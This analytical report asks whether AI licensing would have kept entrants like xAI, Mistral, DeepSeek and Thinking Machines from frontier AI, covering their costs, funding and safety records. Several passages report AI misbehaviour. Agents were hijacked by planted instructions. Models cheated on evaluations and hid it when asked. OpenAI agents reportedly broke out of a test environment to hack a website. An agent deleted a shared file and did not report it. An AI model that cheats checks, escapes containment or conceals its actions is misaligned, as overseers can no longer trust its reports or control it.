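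RAND does not estimate what the levels would cost, but the cost could be large. Suppose that protection against state agencies added 5 percent to the cost of a company's data centers. SpaceX reports that its AI segment, which is essentially the former xAI, had capital spending of $12.7 billion in 2025. Five percent of that is about $640 million, or 64 times the whole assumed compliance budget.

Compliance costs that scale with hardware would fall mainly on the companies with the most hardware, so they would do little to keep small ones out. Fixed costs would be more of a problem for small companies, because a team of security specialists with government clearances costs the same whether it guards 2,000 chips or 200,000. Under Brad Smith's data-center license, a cloud provider could have spread this fixed cost over all its customers.

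The cost of security would also depend on whether a company planned to publish its weights. Mistral, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines would have had to protect an open-weight model only until its release, but a regulator worried enough to require SL4 would probably have forbidden the release.

Anderljung and colleagues did not specify a security level. Requiring SL3 would have roughly fit the assumed budget. Requiring SL5 in 2024 would have stopped every entrant, as well as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because none of them could have bought that protection at any price. SL4 is the most worrying level as a barrier to newcomers in particular, since a rich incumbent might have reached it in a few years while a startup waited.

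### How much money the entrants had

xAI had raised little from outside investors when it trained its first model. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) gives October 2023 as the end of pretraining, and xAI put the development time at four months. In a filing that December, the company reported having sold about $134 million of a planned $1 billion in shares, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's xAI gets $6B in new funding and announces valuation*. The filing is an imperfect guide to xAI's means, because Musk could also draw on his own fortune and his other companies.

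Grok-2 is the first xAI model that would clearly have needed a license under the European threshold, and xAI probably trained it before its $6 billion funding round. Musk said in April 2024 that he hoped to finish training it in May, and xAI announced the round at the end of that month. At $2 per chip-hour, Epoch's compute estimate for Grok-2 implies a chip bill of about $34 million. An additional $10 million license fee would have been a significant expense for a company with $134 million, but investors who were about to put in $6 billion would hardly have withdrawn over it.

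After that, compliance costs became trivial for xAI. The company raised another $6 billion in December 2024 and announced that its Colossus cluster had 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip cost $30,000, the chips alone cost $3 billion. Renting the chips to train Grok-3, the first model above the American threshold, would have cost about $520 million. In July 2025 xAI raised a further $5 billion in shares and $5 billion in debt, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised another $20 billion (xAI, 2026).

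These rounds add up to about $42 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) describes another round, from September 2025, citing an unnamed source. Sacra does not list it separately, and some of the same investors appear in the January round, so the two reports may overlap.

xAI also spent money at a rate that no other entrant approached. Sacra cites internal documents showing $7.8 billion in cash spent in the first nine months of 2025. That is about $29 million a day, so the assumed yearly cost of a license would have paid for some eight hours of xAI's operations. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the company in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). In the first three months of that year, SpaceX's AI segment spent another $7.7 billion on capital equipment.

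Mistral started with the least capital of the companies with outside investors. It raised a seed round of €105 million (about $113 million) in June 2023, weeks after its founding and before it had a product. That paid for Mistral 7B, a small model that neither compute threshold would have covered. Mistral raised €385 million more in December 2023 and released Mistral Large in February 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Wall Street Journal that training the model had cost less than €20 million.

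A license for Mistral Large would therefore have cost about half as much as the training, but only about 2 percent of the €490 million Mistral had raised by then. It might have been harder to afford if the law required a development license, because Mistral would have had to apply before the training run, possibly in the autumn of 2023, when it still depended on its seed money. In June 2024, a month before releasing Mistral Large 2, the company raised €600 million in shares and debt. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. These rounds total about €2.8 billion, about a fifteenth of xAI's total.

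SSI had money long before it had a model. In September 2024, three months after its founding, it had ten employees and $1 billion in cash (Business Day, 2024). It reportedly raised another $2 billion in March 2025, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The round valued SSI at $32 billion, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* adds that Google was selling its own AI chips to the company.

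Nvidia then agreed in July 2026 to invest $5 billion in SSI, according to a source quoted in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). SSI said the investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, explaining that "our research is worth scaling," according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

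SSI's total funding is uncertain. The reported rounds before Nvidia's investment add up to $3 billion, but SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites a figure of more than $7 billion from the data firm PitchBook. Either sum would have covered decades of the assumed compliance cost. Hiring would have been a bigger problem, because the assumed team of ten compliance and safety staff would have doubled SSI's headcount in 2024. By August 2026, SSI had more than 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and could have absorbed such a team more easily.

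Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its seed round in 2025, about 18 times as much as Mistral had two years earlier. In March 2026, it announced a "significant investment" from Nvidia and a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). It released Inkling that July. By the same calculation as before, renting the chips to train Inkling would have cost about $12 million, or 0.6 percent of the seed round. The total cost was surely higher, since a new laboratory has to run many experiments before training its first big model.

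Thinking Machines Lab was seeking more money that autumn, though it did not need it to comply with a license for Inkling. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, described talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* reported that the company formally opened the round on November 5, seeking $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion before the investment.

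The table compares each company's money with the chip cost of its first model that would have needed a license under the European threshold or a threshold set at GPT-4's capability. The estimates assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Company | Model | Money raised by then | Chip cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-2, 2024 | $134 million by December 2023, $6 billion more in May 2024 | $34 million |
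| Mistral | Mistral Large, 2024 | €490 million | $12 million (Mensch: under €20 million) |
| DeepSeek | V3, 2024 (capability line only) | No outside rounds; its parent company paid | $5.6 million |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, 2026 | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | $12 million |
| SSI | None by the end of 2025 | $3 billion in reported rounds | Unknown |

Nvidia has invested in xAI, SSI and Thinking Machines, and much of that money will return to Nvidia as payment for chips, as Globes points out about the SSI deal. Money spent on chips isn't available to pay auditors, so an entrant's headline funding somewhat overstates what it could freely spend on compliance. For a company with billions of dollars, the difference would matter only if it were enormous.

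### Why DeepSeek's $5.6 million is misleading

DeepSeek's report on V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million, at $2 per chip-hour, which leaves out the earlier research. Judged by that figure alone, DeepSeek looks like the entrant that couldn't have afforded a license, since a $10 million compliance bill would have almost tripled the cost. When the figure became famous in January 2025, many readers took it for the cost of building DeepSeek's technology.

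The figure also prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them only for as long as the training lasted. Repeating the training run would require access to a cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, buying them would cost $61 million, before networking, buildings and electricity. The figure leaves out salaries and the cost of data too.

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the further training that turned V3 into its reasoning model, R1, had cost about $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. That is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what V3 took, so R1 was also well below the European compute threshold. Like the figure for V3, the $294,000 covers the successful run and not the work that led up to it.

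DeepSeek's resources came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded, which managed billions of dollars and had used machine learning to trade for years. In 2021 the fund invested about 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million, in a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2. DeepSeek's engineers later described it as having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. High-Flyer had bought them before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China in October 2022. So DeepSeek began in 2023 with more computing equipment than Mistral could have bought with its entire seed round.

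Estimates of later chip purchases are less certain. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100 generation, including weaker versions made for China. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost $944 million. DeepSeek has not confirmed these numbers, and High-Flyer may use many of the chips for trading. Even if the server estimate were ten times too high, the servers would have cost $160 million, nearly 30 times the published training cost.

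Liang could therefore have paid for tests, auditors and staff. He had no outside shareholders to persuade during DeepSeek's first two years, so he could have approved the expense himself. Because DeepSeek depended on a single fund, a bad year in the markets could have cut its budget, but a compliance bill of $10 million would have been a minor part of that problem.

### Ten million dollars in proportion

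The same fixed cost can be negligible for one organization and prohibitive for another. Take the assumed $10 million a year and compare it with three sums:

| Source of money | Amount | Share taken by one year's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' seed round | $2 billion | 0.5 percent |
| Mistral's seed round | $113 million | 9 percent |
| A university research grant (assumed) | $1 million | 1,000 percent |

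The cost of complying is negligible for Thinking Machines, but it is ten times the university group's $1 million grant, so the group could not comply however good its safety practice was. This matters only if the law covers models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, because the grant could not buy close to that much compute.

Compliance would have taken 9 percent of Mistral's seed money in one year and 18 percent over two, which is a lot for a company of a few dozen people. But Mistral could have asked investors for more. Press reports valued the company at about $260 million after the seed round. At that valuation, the founders and first investors would have given up less than 4 percent of the company to raise an extra $10 million. They would have disliked it, but founders regularly give up larger stakes for less.

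The result doesn't depend much on the assumed cost of compliance. A cost of $30 million a year would take 27 percent of Mistral's seed round and 1.5 percent of Thinking Machines'. Compliance would have to cost $56 million a year to use up half of Mistral's seed money in that time, which is more than three times METR's 2024 donation. A regulator could have imposed that cost only by demanding security at RAND's upper levels. Mistral could also have avoided it at little expense by keeping to small models until its next round, as it did.

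### Laboratories that gave up without a license

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were well funded but left the frontier in 2024, when no license was required. They were founded in 2021 or 2022, so they are not entrants in the sense used here, but they show what besides licensing could stop a company of this kind.

Inflection was the richest. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, and it raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, more than ten times Mistral's seed round of the same month. In early March 2024 it released a model it described as close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had users but no good source of revenue, and the next model would have cost far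 more than the last. What remained of Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses, and its new chief executive, Sean White, said it would no longer compete to build the leading models.

Adept trained its own AI models to operate ordinary software for office workers. It had raised about $415 million when Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and much of the team in June 2024. Adept said that continuing to train its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money, so it chose to concentrate on products instead.

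Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personalities, had raised about $190 million. In August 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and licensed the startup's technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its chatbots and began to rely more on models made by others. Its interim chief executive, Dom Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a startup with a very large budget.

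The cost of computing was a factor in all three cases, but not the only one. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also wanted the startups' staff, and offered them resources that no startup could match. Investors had also become more cautious. When SSI raised its first billion in September 2024, Business Day reported that interest in companies that could be unprofitable for years had generally waned, leading several founders to leave for technology giants.

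Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest training runs has been growing 2.4-fold a year. A company that could just afford a $50 million run in early 2023 would have needed about $290 million to hold the same position two years later. The assumed license cost is small compared with this growth. If a leading run costs $100 million today, an equally competitive one will cost $110 million in about forty days. A yearly compliance bill of $10 million would therefore have raised a company's costs about as much as starting such a run six weeks later.

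Complying would have cost Inflection 0.7 percent of the roughly $1.5 billion it raised in total, Adept 2.4 percent of its funding and Character.AI about 5 percent. None of these shares looks large enough to have stopped any of the three companies. At most, a license might have brought forward the sale of Character.AI, which was already likely. The effect would have been larger than these shares suggest if the prospect of a license had also made investors less willing to fund such companies.

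Even xAI did not stay independent. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, and said Musk rescued it by merging it with SpaceX, his profitable rocket business. SpaceX reports that the AI segment lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025. Spending on chips and data centers had caused xAI's financial trouble, and the assumed cost of a license would have increased the loss by less than 0.2 percent.

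Judging affordability by the surviving companies is biased, because they are the ones that found money. A founder without Sutskever's or Murati's reputation might have raised $30 million and would have had to spend a third of it on the first year of a license. Under a compute threshold, that founder would have been unlikely to need a license, since the chips alone for a run at 10^25 FLOP would have cost more than a third of the money, and a serious attempt would have cost far more.

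A capability line fixed at GPT-4, by contrast, would have covered more companies each year, including poorer ones, and the poorest would have paid more for the license than for training the model. DeepSeek showed that a company with good engineers and access to a cluster could pass that line in a final run costing less than $6 million, and the cost has continued to fall.

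## Would the entrants have met the safety standards?

Most of the entrants could have paid for safety testing, but few have published much of it. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, searched nine developers' documents for tests of five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming against the developer, and manipulation of people. It found none for DeepSeek-V4 or Mistral Large 3. xAI had tested Grok 4.1 for all of the dangers except automated AI research.

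A company's silence is weak evidence of poor safety practice. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and a licensing office would have seen much more than the public does. But the public record shows how close each company already was to the standards of Anderljung and colleagues.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. A week later Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that it had come out without a system card, the safety report that leading laboratories normally publish with a new model. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the release.

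xAI would have released Grok 4 even if it had needed a deployment license. If it had finished its tests by July 9 but not written them up, the license would only have required some paperwork. If it did the testing afterwards, the license would have delayed the release by perhaps six weeks.

The November 2025 tests of Grok 4.1 include questions on biology and chemistry, faulty laboratory protocols for the model to correct, and hacking exercises. xAI compared the results with those of other models but gave Grok 4.1 no overall risk rating. One of the institute's reviewers complained of "gaping holes." xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a newer model, which the institute did not grade. xAI tested that model on several thousand harmful requests in six languages and on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. Those two tests measure whether the model refuses, not what it could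 do if it complied.

DeepSeek did test R1, its reasoning model, but did not publish the results until eight months after releasing it. In the supplement to its September 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about equal to GPT-4o's, and higher when DeepSeek's own filter screens the conversation. Most of these tests also concern refusals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model had done worse than nearly any other in Anthropic's test of whether models give out information useful for bioweapons. He added that he did not think the model was dangerous yet.

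Of the companies with models on the market, Mistral has published the least about safety. When it released its first model in September 2023, it wrote that the chat version had no moderation mechanisms and that it hoped to work with users on guardrails. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, which sells safety tools, reported that two of Mistral's image-reading models were 60 times as likely as GPT-4o to produce text about the sexual exploitation of children. Enkrypt had a commercial interest in alarming results, but Mistral had published no tests to compare them with.

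Thinking Machines Lab did better on documentation. Its announcement of Inkling in July 2026 has a section on safety and links to a model card. The company also wrote that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, which would have helped a license application. Anderljung and colleagues would treat a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm beyond what people could do without it. A company could therefore more easily show that its model is not dangerous if stronger models are already on the market. The argument is weaker if those stronger models refuse dangerous requests and the company's model complies.

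SSI had released no model by August 2026, when Globes reported that one might be close, so outsiders had nothing to test. In its founding statement of June 2024, SSI promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. The company is also unusually secretive. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before an interview. Such secrecy would have counted in SSI's favor in an inspection of its protection against theft, but it might have made it harder for an auditor to examine unreleased models.

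### Examination by outsiders

The incumbents have a clear lead in outside testing. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the American and British governments' testing institutes and several private evaluators access to it. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, and some testers received a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind and Meta also used several outside firms. The Future of Life Institute lists only the British institute as an outside tester for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It found no public mention of outside testing before release for DeepSeek or Mistral, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 did not specify any.

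xAI has since become more open to such tests, or at least to publicizing them. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes an analysis of Grok 4.6 by an outside company, LatchBio. Grok 4.6 was the best model tested at refusing disguised and hazardous biological tasks while still completing routine work. A company is more likely to announce a test that its model won, but the result does suggest that xAI could build good safeguards when it tried.

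Besides model testing, Anderljung and colleagues want third parties to audit the procedures and results of the developer's own risk assessments. The institute found no such review at any of the nine companies. It also found that OpenAI was using the model widely inside the company before outside testing had ended, which is one of the situations a development license is supposed to control. A strict regulator would therefore have had to reject OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as well as the entrants, at least until they hired auditors.

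Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release without asking the developer. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek, summarized in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and some of its own.

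The largest differences were in security. CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety training. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In another test, CAISI gave AI agents a task and exposed them to instructions planted by an attacker. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

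CAISI was hardly a neutral judge. President Trump's AI plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and it also scored them on how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the study as proof that "American AI dominates." Still, a gap between 94 and 8 percent is too wide for the choice of questions to explain. Open release probably does not explain it either, because the American models included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes.

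Whether these numbers would have kept DeepSeek from getting a license depends on what R1 could do, because weak safeguards matter little on a model that can't provide dangerous information. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, so DeepSeek had the weakest safeguards on a somewhat less capable model.

### Rules for deciding on release

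xAI and Mistral had both promised to write rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they and 14 other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies were to publish these frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

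xAI published a draft on time, said it would revise it within three months, and missed that deadline. The final Risk Management Framework came out in August 2025, around the same time as the Grok 4 card. For loss of control, meaning a model that escapes human direction, its main criterion for release was a score on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to lie. xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time. According to xAI's model cards, Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases and Grok 4.1 in up to 49 percent.

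A model can lie in 49 percent of cases and still meet the limit, so the limit doesn't constrain a developer much. It may also measure the wrong thing. In a discussion of the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong, one participant called lying under pressure "near-totally unrelated to misalignment risk." The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also noted that the framework names nobody with the authority to stop a release. Still, xAI had on paper done what it promised in Seoul, though it was six months late.

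Mistral had still not published a framework by June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline. This is the clearest case of an entrant failing to meet its own safety commitment, and Mistral had plenty of money by then. DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul, but it joined a similar pledge by Chinese companies in December 2024. It has not published a framework either.

A framework can change what a regulator concludes about a model. Meta judged that its Muse Spark model reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. A licensing office could have checked that reasoning and asked for more evidence, but Mistral and DeepSeek would have given it nothing comparable.

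A developer might have had to delay releasing a model's weights even without any finding of severe risk. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that when the assessment is inconclusive, the weights should be kept from high-risk parties during the monitoring period of perhaps 12 months. Their example of such a model is a general assistant that can read and synthesize scientific literature as well as a human but has no new ideas. A regulator might well have put DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large 2 in that category. Since an open release gives the weights to everyone, DeepSeek might have had to wait a year to publish V3's weights, while offering the model through its own chatbot.

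### Monitoring after release

xAI has the worst record of public incidents among the entrants. In May 2025 Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said an employee had changed the model's instructions without authorization. It promised to publish those instructions and to set up a team to watch Grok around the clock. In July, a day before the launch of Grok 4, the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI apologized and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours.

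The third incident was worse. Around the turn of 2026, X users had Grok edit photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok produced a very large number of these images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, British and European regulators opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature in January.

A license might not have prevented either of the 2025 incidents, which both followed changes to the software or instructions around a model already on the market. Anderljung and colleagues would require a light risk assessment before "large updates" to a deployed model, but they admit that the term still needs defining, and a few lines of new instructions might not have counted. They also reserve their strictest measures for severe risks to public safety, such as help with biological weapons, and neither antisemitic posts nor sexual images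 fit that category easily. Producing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries whether or not the producer has a license.

The framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley would have been tougher on xAI, since it required developers to report harmful incidents and submit to audits by the oversight body. Three serious failures in nine months could have led that body to impose conditions on xAI or threaten its license. But the first failure came three months after Grok-3 went on the market.

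xAI could at least change Grok within hours, because Grok runs on xAI's own computers. Mistral, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have given up that option for their open models. For models with some dangerous uses, Anderljung and colleagues list restrictions on fine-tuning (further training by customers) among the possible safeguards, whereas Thinking Machines Lab built its business on fine-tuning. In one demonstration, Inkling wrote and ran a training job on itself and came out unable to use the letter "e." Customers can use the same method to train away a refusal, and no test of the original Inkling would reveal the result.

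### How the incumbents compare

The Future of Life Institute graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to June 3, 2026. The institute's staff collected the evidence, seven outside experts assigned grades, and the institute averaged them. The experts were to judge the companies against fixed standards, so in principle every company could have earned an A. This table leaves out two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Z.ai, and shows the overall grade and the three areas most relevant to a license.

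| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

All three entrants failed overall, and every incumbent did better. But the overall grade is a poor substitute for a licensing decision, because it depends partly on whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, answered the institute's questionnaire and protected whistleblowers. The four incumbents in the table returned the questionnaire, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

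The risk assessment grades are closer to what a license examiner would have checked. On the institute's scale, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. If the examiner had required a C, three incumbents would have passed, and Meta would have failed along with xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. No company would have passed if the examiner had required a B, which means robust assessments.

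The incumbents' frameworks have also become less strict. According to the institute, all four have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety group. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. A license that required a binding promise to stop would have forced Anthropic and OpenAI to rewrite their rules too.

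### Unable or unwilling?

For most of the period, no American law required any of these tests. A company that skipped them saved time and money and risked only bad press. Under a licensing regime, it would have had a strong reason to run them, because its product launch would have depended on them. The entrants' conduct is therefore weak evidence that they would have refused.

xAI's behavior supports this. In its later Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, xAI (2025) states that the document complies with California's new transparency law for frontier developers. xAI updated it on December 30, 2025, two days before that law took effect. The same company had missed its own voluntary deadline by three months earlier that year. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, which asks for a safety framework. DeepSeek operates under Chinese rules that require a security assessment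 before a public launch, although the Future of Life Institute found no binding Chinese rule on frontier risks such as help with weapons.

The entrants also had the skills to meet the standards. Most of them had at least one founder from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Several of the tests xAI used for Grok 4.1 are public benchmarks that any competent laboratory can run in a few days. The most demanding kind of test is a human uplift trial, in which volunteers attempt a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The institute found no such trial of the current flagship model at any of the nine companies, established or new.

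A company could still have refused a license whose terms conflicted with its business or its founders' views. Reviewers for the institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk. A founder who thinks the risks are invented may still complete the paperwork, as companies often follow rules they dislike. Mistral would have found a ban on publishing weights harder to accept, because its customers chose it partly so that they could run the models themselves. It might then have sold access to closed models, as it already did with some products.

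The doubt about xAI is its reliability. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and supported a California safety bill in 2024, so he had no principled objection to regulation. But xAI's record of late documents and repeated incidents suggests it would have applied for a license at the last moment with an incomplete application. A licensing office that enforced its rules could have sent the application back, and xAI had the money to fix it.

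### Process standards and outcome standards

Most of these companies would probably have met a process standard that required a developer to test for a published list of dangers, admit auditors, write a safety framework, protect its weights and report incidents. The developer would have had to report its test results honestly, but the results would not have had to be good. xAI would have had to add a test of automated AI research, hire auditors and put someone in charge of stopping releases. DeepSeek and Mistral would have started with almost no documentation and needed several months of work. Thinking Machines could have built on its existing model card. SSI would have had to admit an auditor.

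A company can comply with such a rule without becoming much safer, as xAI's limit on lying shows. A regulator could set the limits itself, but it would then be moving toward an outcome standard and would need tests that show whether a model is safe.

Nobody has such tests. The institute reports that Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help people produce known chemical or biological weapons, and applied stronger protections as a precaution. Anthropic also reported that the latest models solve nearly all of its standard hacking exercises, so those exercises can't measure further progress. Apollo Research, which looked for scheming in GPT-5.5, "did not find evidence" of a substantially higher risk than in earlier models. A careful evaluator can't say much more than that, because failing to find a danger doesn't prove there is none.

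If a model behaves well in every one of *n* independent test runs, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate under the same conditions is below roughly 3/*n*. After 125 perfect runs, the model could still fail in up to about 2.4 percent of cases. Showing that it fails less than once in a million runs would take about 3 million perfect runs. Even then, the result covers only situations like those in the test, and a malicious user will look for different ones.

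Models can also distort the tests by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts at hacking tasks, or 14.1 percent, and that the lowest rate among the five OpenAI and Anthropic models was 7.8 percent. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or attacked computers outside the exercise. They did not always admit it when researchers asked afterwards, and their written reasoning did not reveal every case. The institute's staff check the runs by hand before publishing results, which a licensing office with dozens of applicants would have struggled to do.

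Incumbents would also have struggled to meet an outcome standard, such as a requirement to prove that a model stays under control. OpenAI would have lost its license under that requirement in July 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment that month and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

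A regulator would more likely have settled for a pass mark on an available test, and its choice of mark would have decided who could enter. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

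OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Moonshot's open model was also among the worst. But an incumbent's model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so results can vary widely among one developer's models.

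With a pass mark of 10 percent, Google could have sold Gemini 4 Neon but not Gemini 3.8 Flash, and xAI could not have sold Grok 4.7. With a pass mark of 4.1 percent, only models from OpenAI and Anthropic would have qualified, because their models had the seven lowest rates. Critics of licensing feared this outcome in 2023, and a regulator could have produced it without intending to protect incumbents, by choosing a number that looked reasonably strict.

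Some other pass marks would have favored newcomers. If a new model had only needed to be no more capable of causing harm than those already licensed, Mistral and Thinking Machines would have passed easily, since their models trailed the leaders. If it had needed to resist misuse as well as the licensed models, DeepSeek would have failed in 2025, when its jailbreak rate was 94 percent, compared with 8 percent for those models. DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse more often, but users who download the weights can undo that training. To keep meeting the standard after release, it would probably have had to keep the weights private.

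## Would an American license have reached DeepSeek and Mistral?

Congress could have required xAI to get a license before training a model in Memphis, but it had no such power over a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris. An American license would have reached DeepSeek and Mistral only where their business depended on an American data center, cloud provider, customer or chip.

### Where American law touches a foreign laboratory

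DeepSeek and Mistral did not have to train in the United States, where a development license works best because inspectors can visit the data center and courts can fine the owner.

American cloud companies must obey American law even when they rent out computers abroad, so Congress could tell them to serve only licensed developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order took a small step in this direction by directing the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. The department proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

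A deployment license would control sales to American customers. The government could enforce it against a foreign company through the American businesses that carry its product, such as app stores and cloud platforms.

Export rules reach furthest abroad. The United States claims authority over many chips made in other countries with American technology. Nvidia's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but shipping them to China requires American permission.

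| What the United States controls | Effect on DeepSeek | Effect on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Training on American soil | None, since it trained in China | None, if it trained in Europe |
| American cloud providers | Little, since it had its own cluster | Some, though it could switch to European providers |
| Sales to American customers | Could close its app and paid service | Could close its sales in the United States |
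| Advanced chips | Export controls since October 2022 | Almost none in practice |

Mistral had ties to American companies, despite its image as a European champion. When it released its first model in September 2023, it thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for help running its cluster, along with the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. In February 2024 it began to sell Mistral Large through Microsoft's cloud. An American license could have made its arrangements with CoreWeave and Microsoft conditional on safety tests. Losing the American market would have hurt Mistral, but it could still have trained models on European machines and sold them to European customers.

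### An app that officials could close and weights that they could not recall

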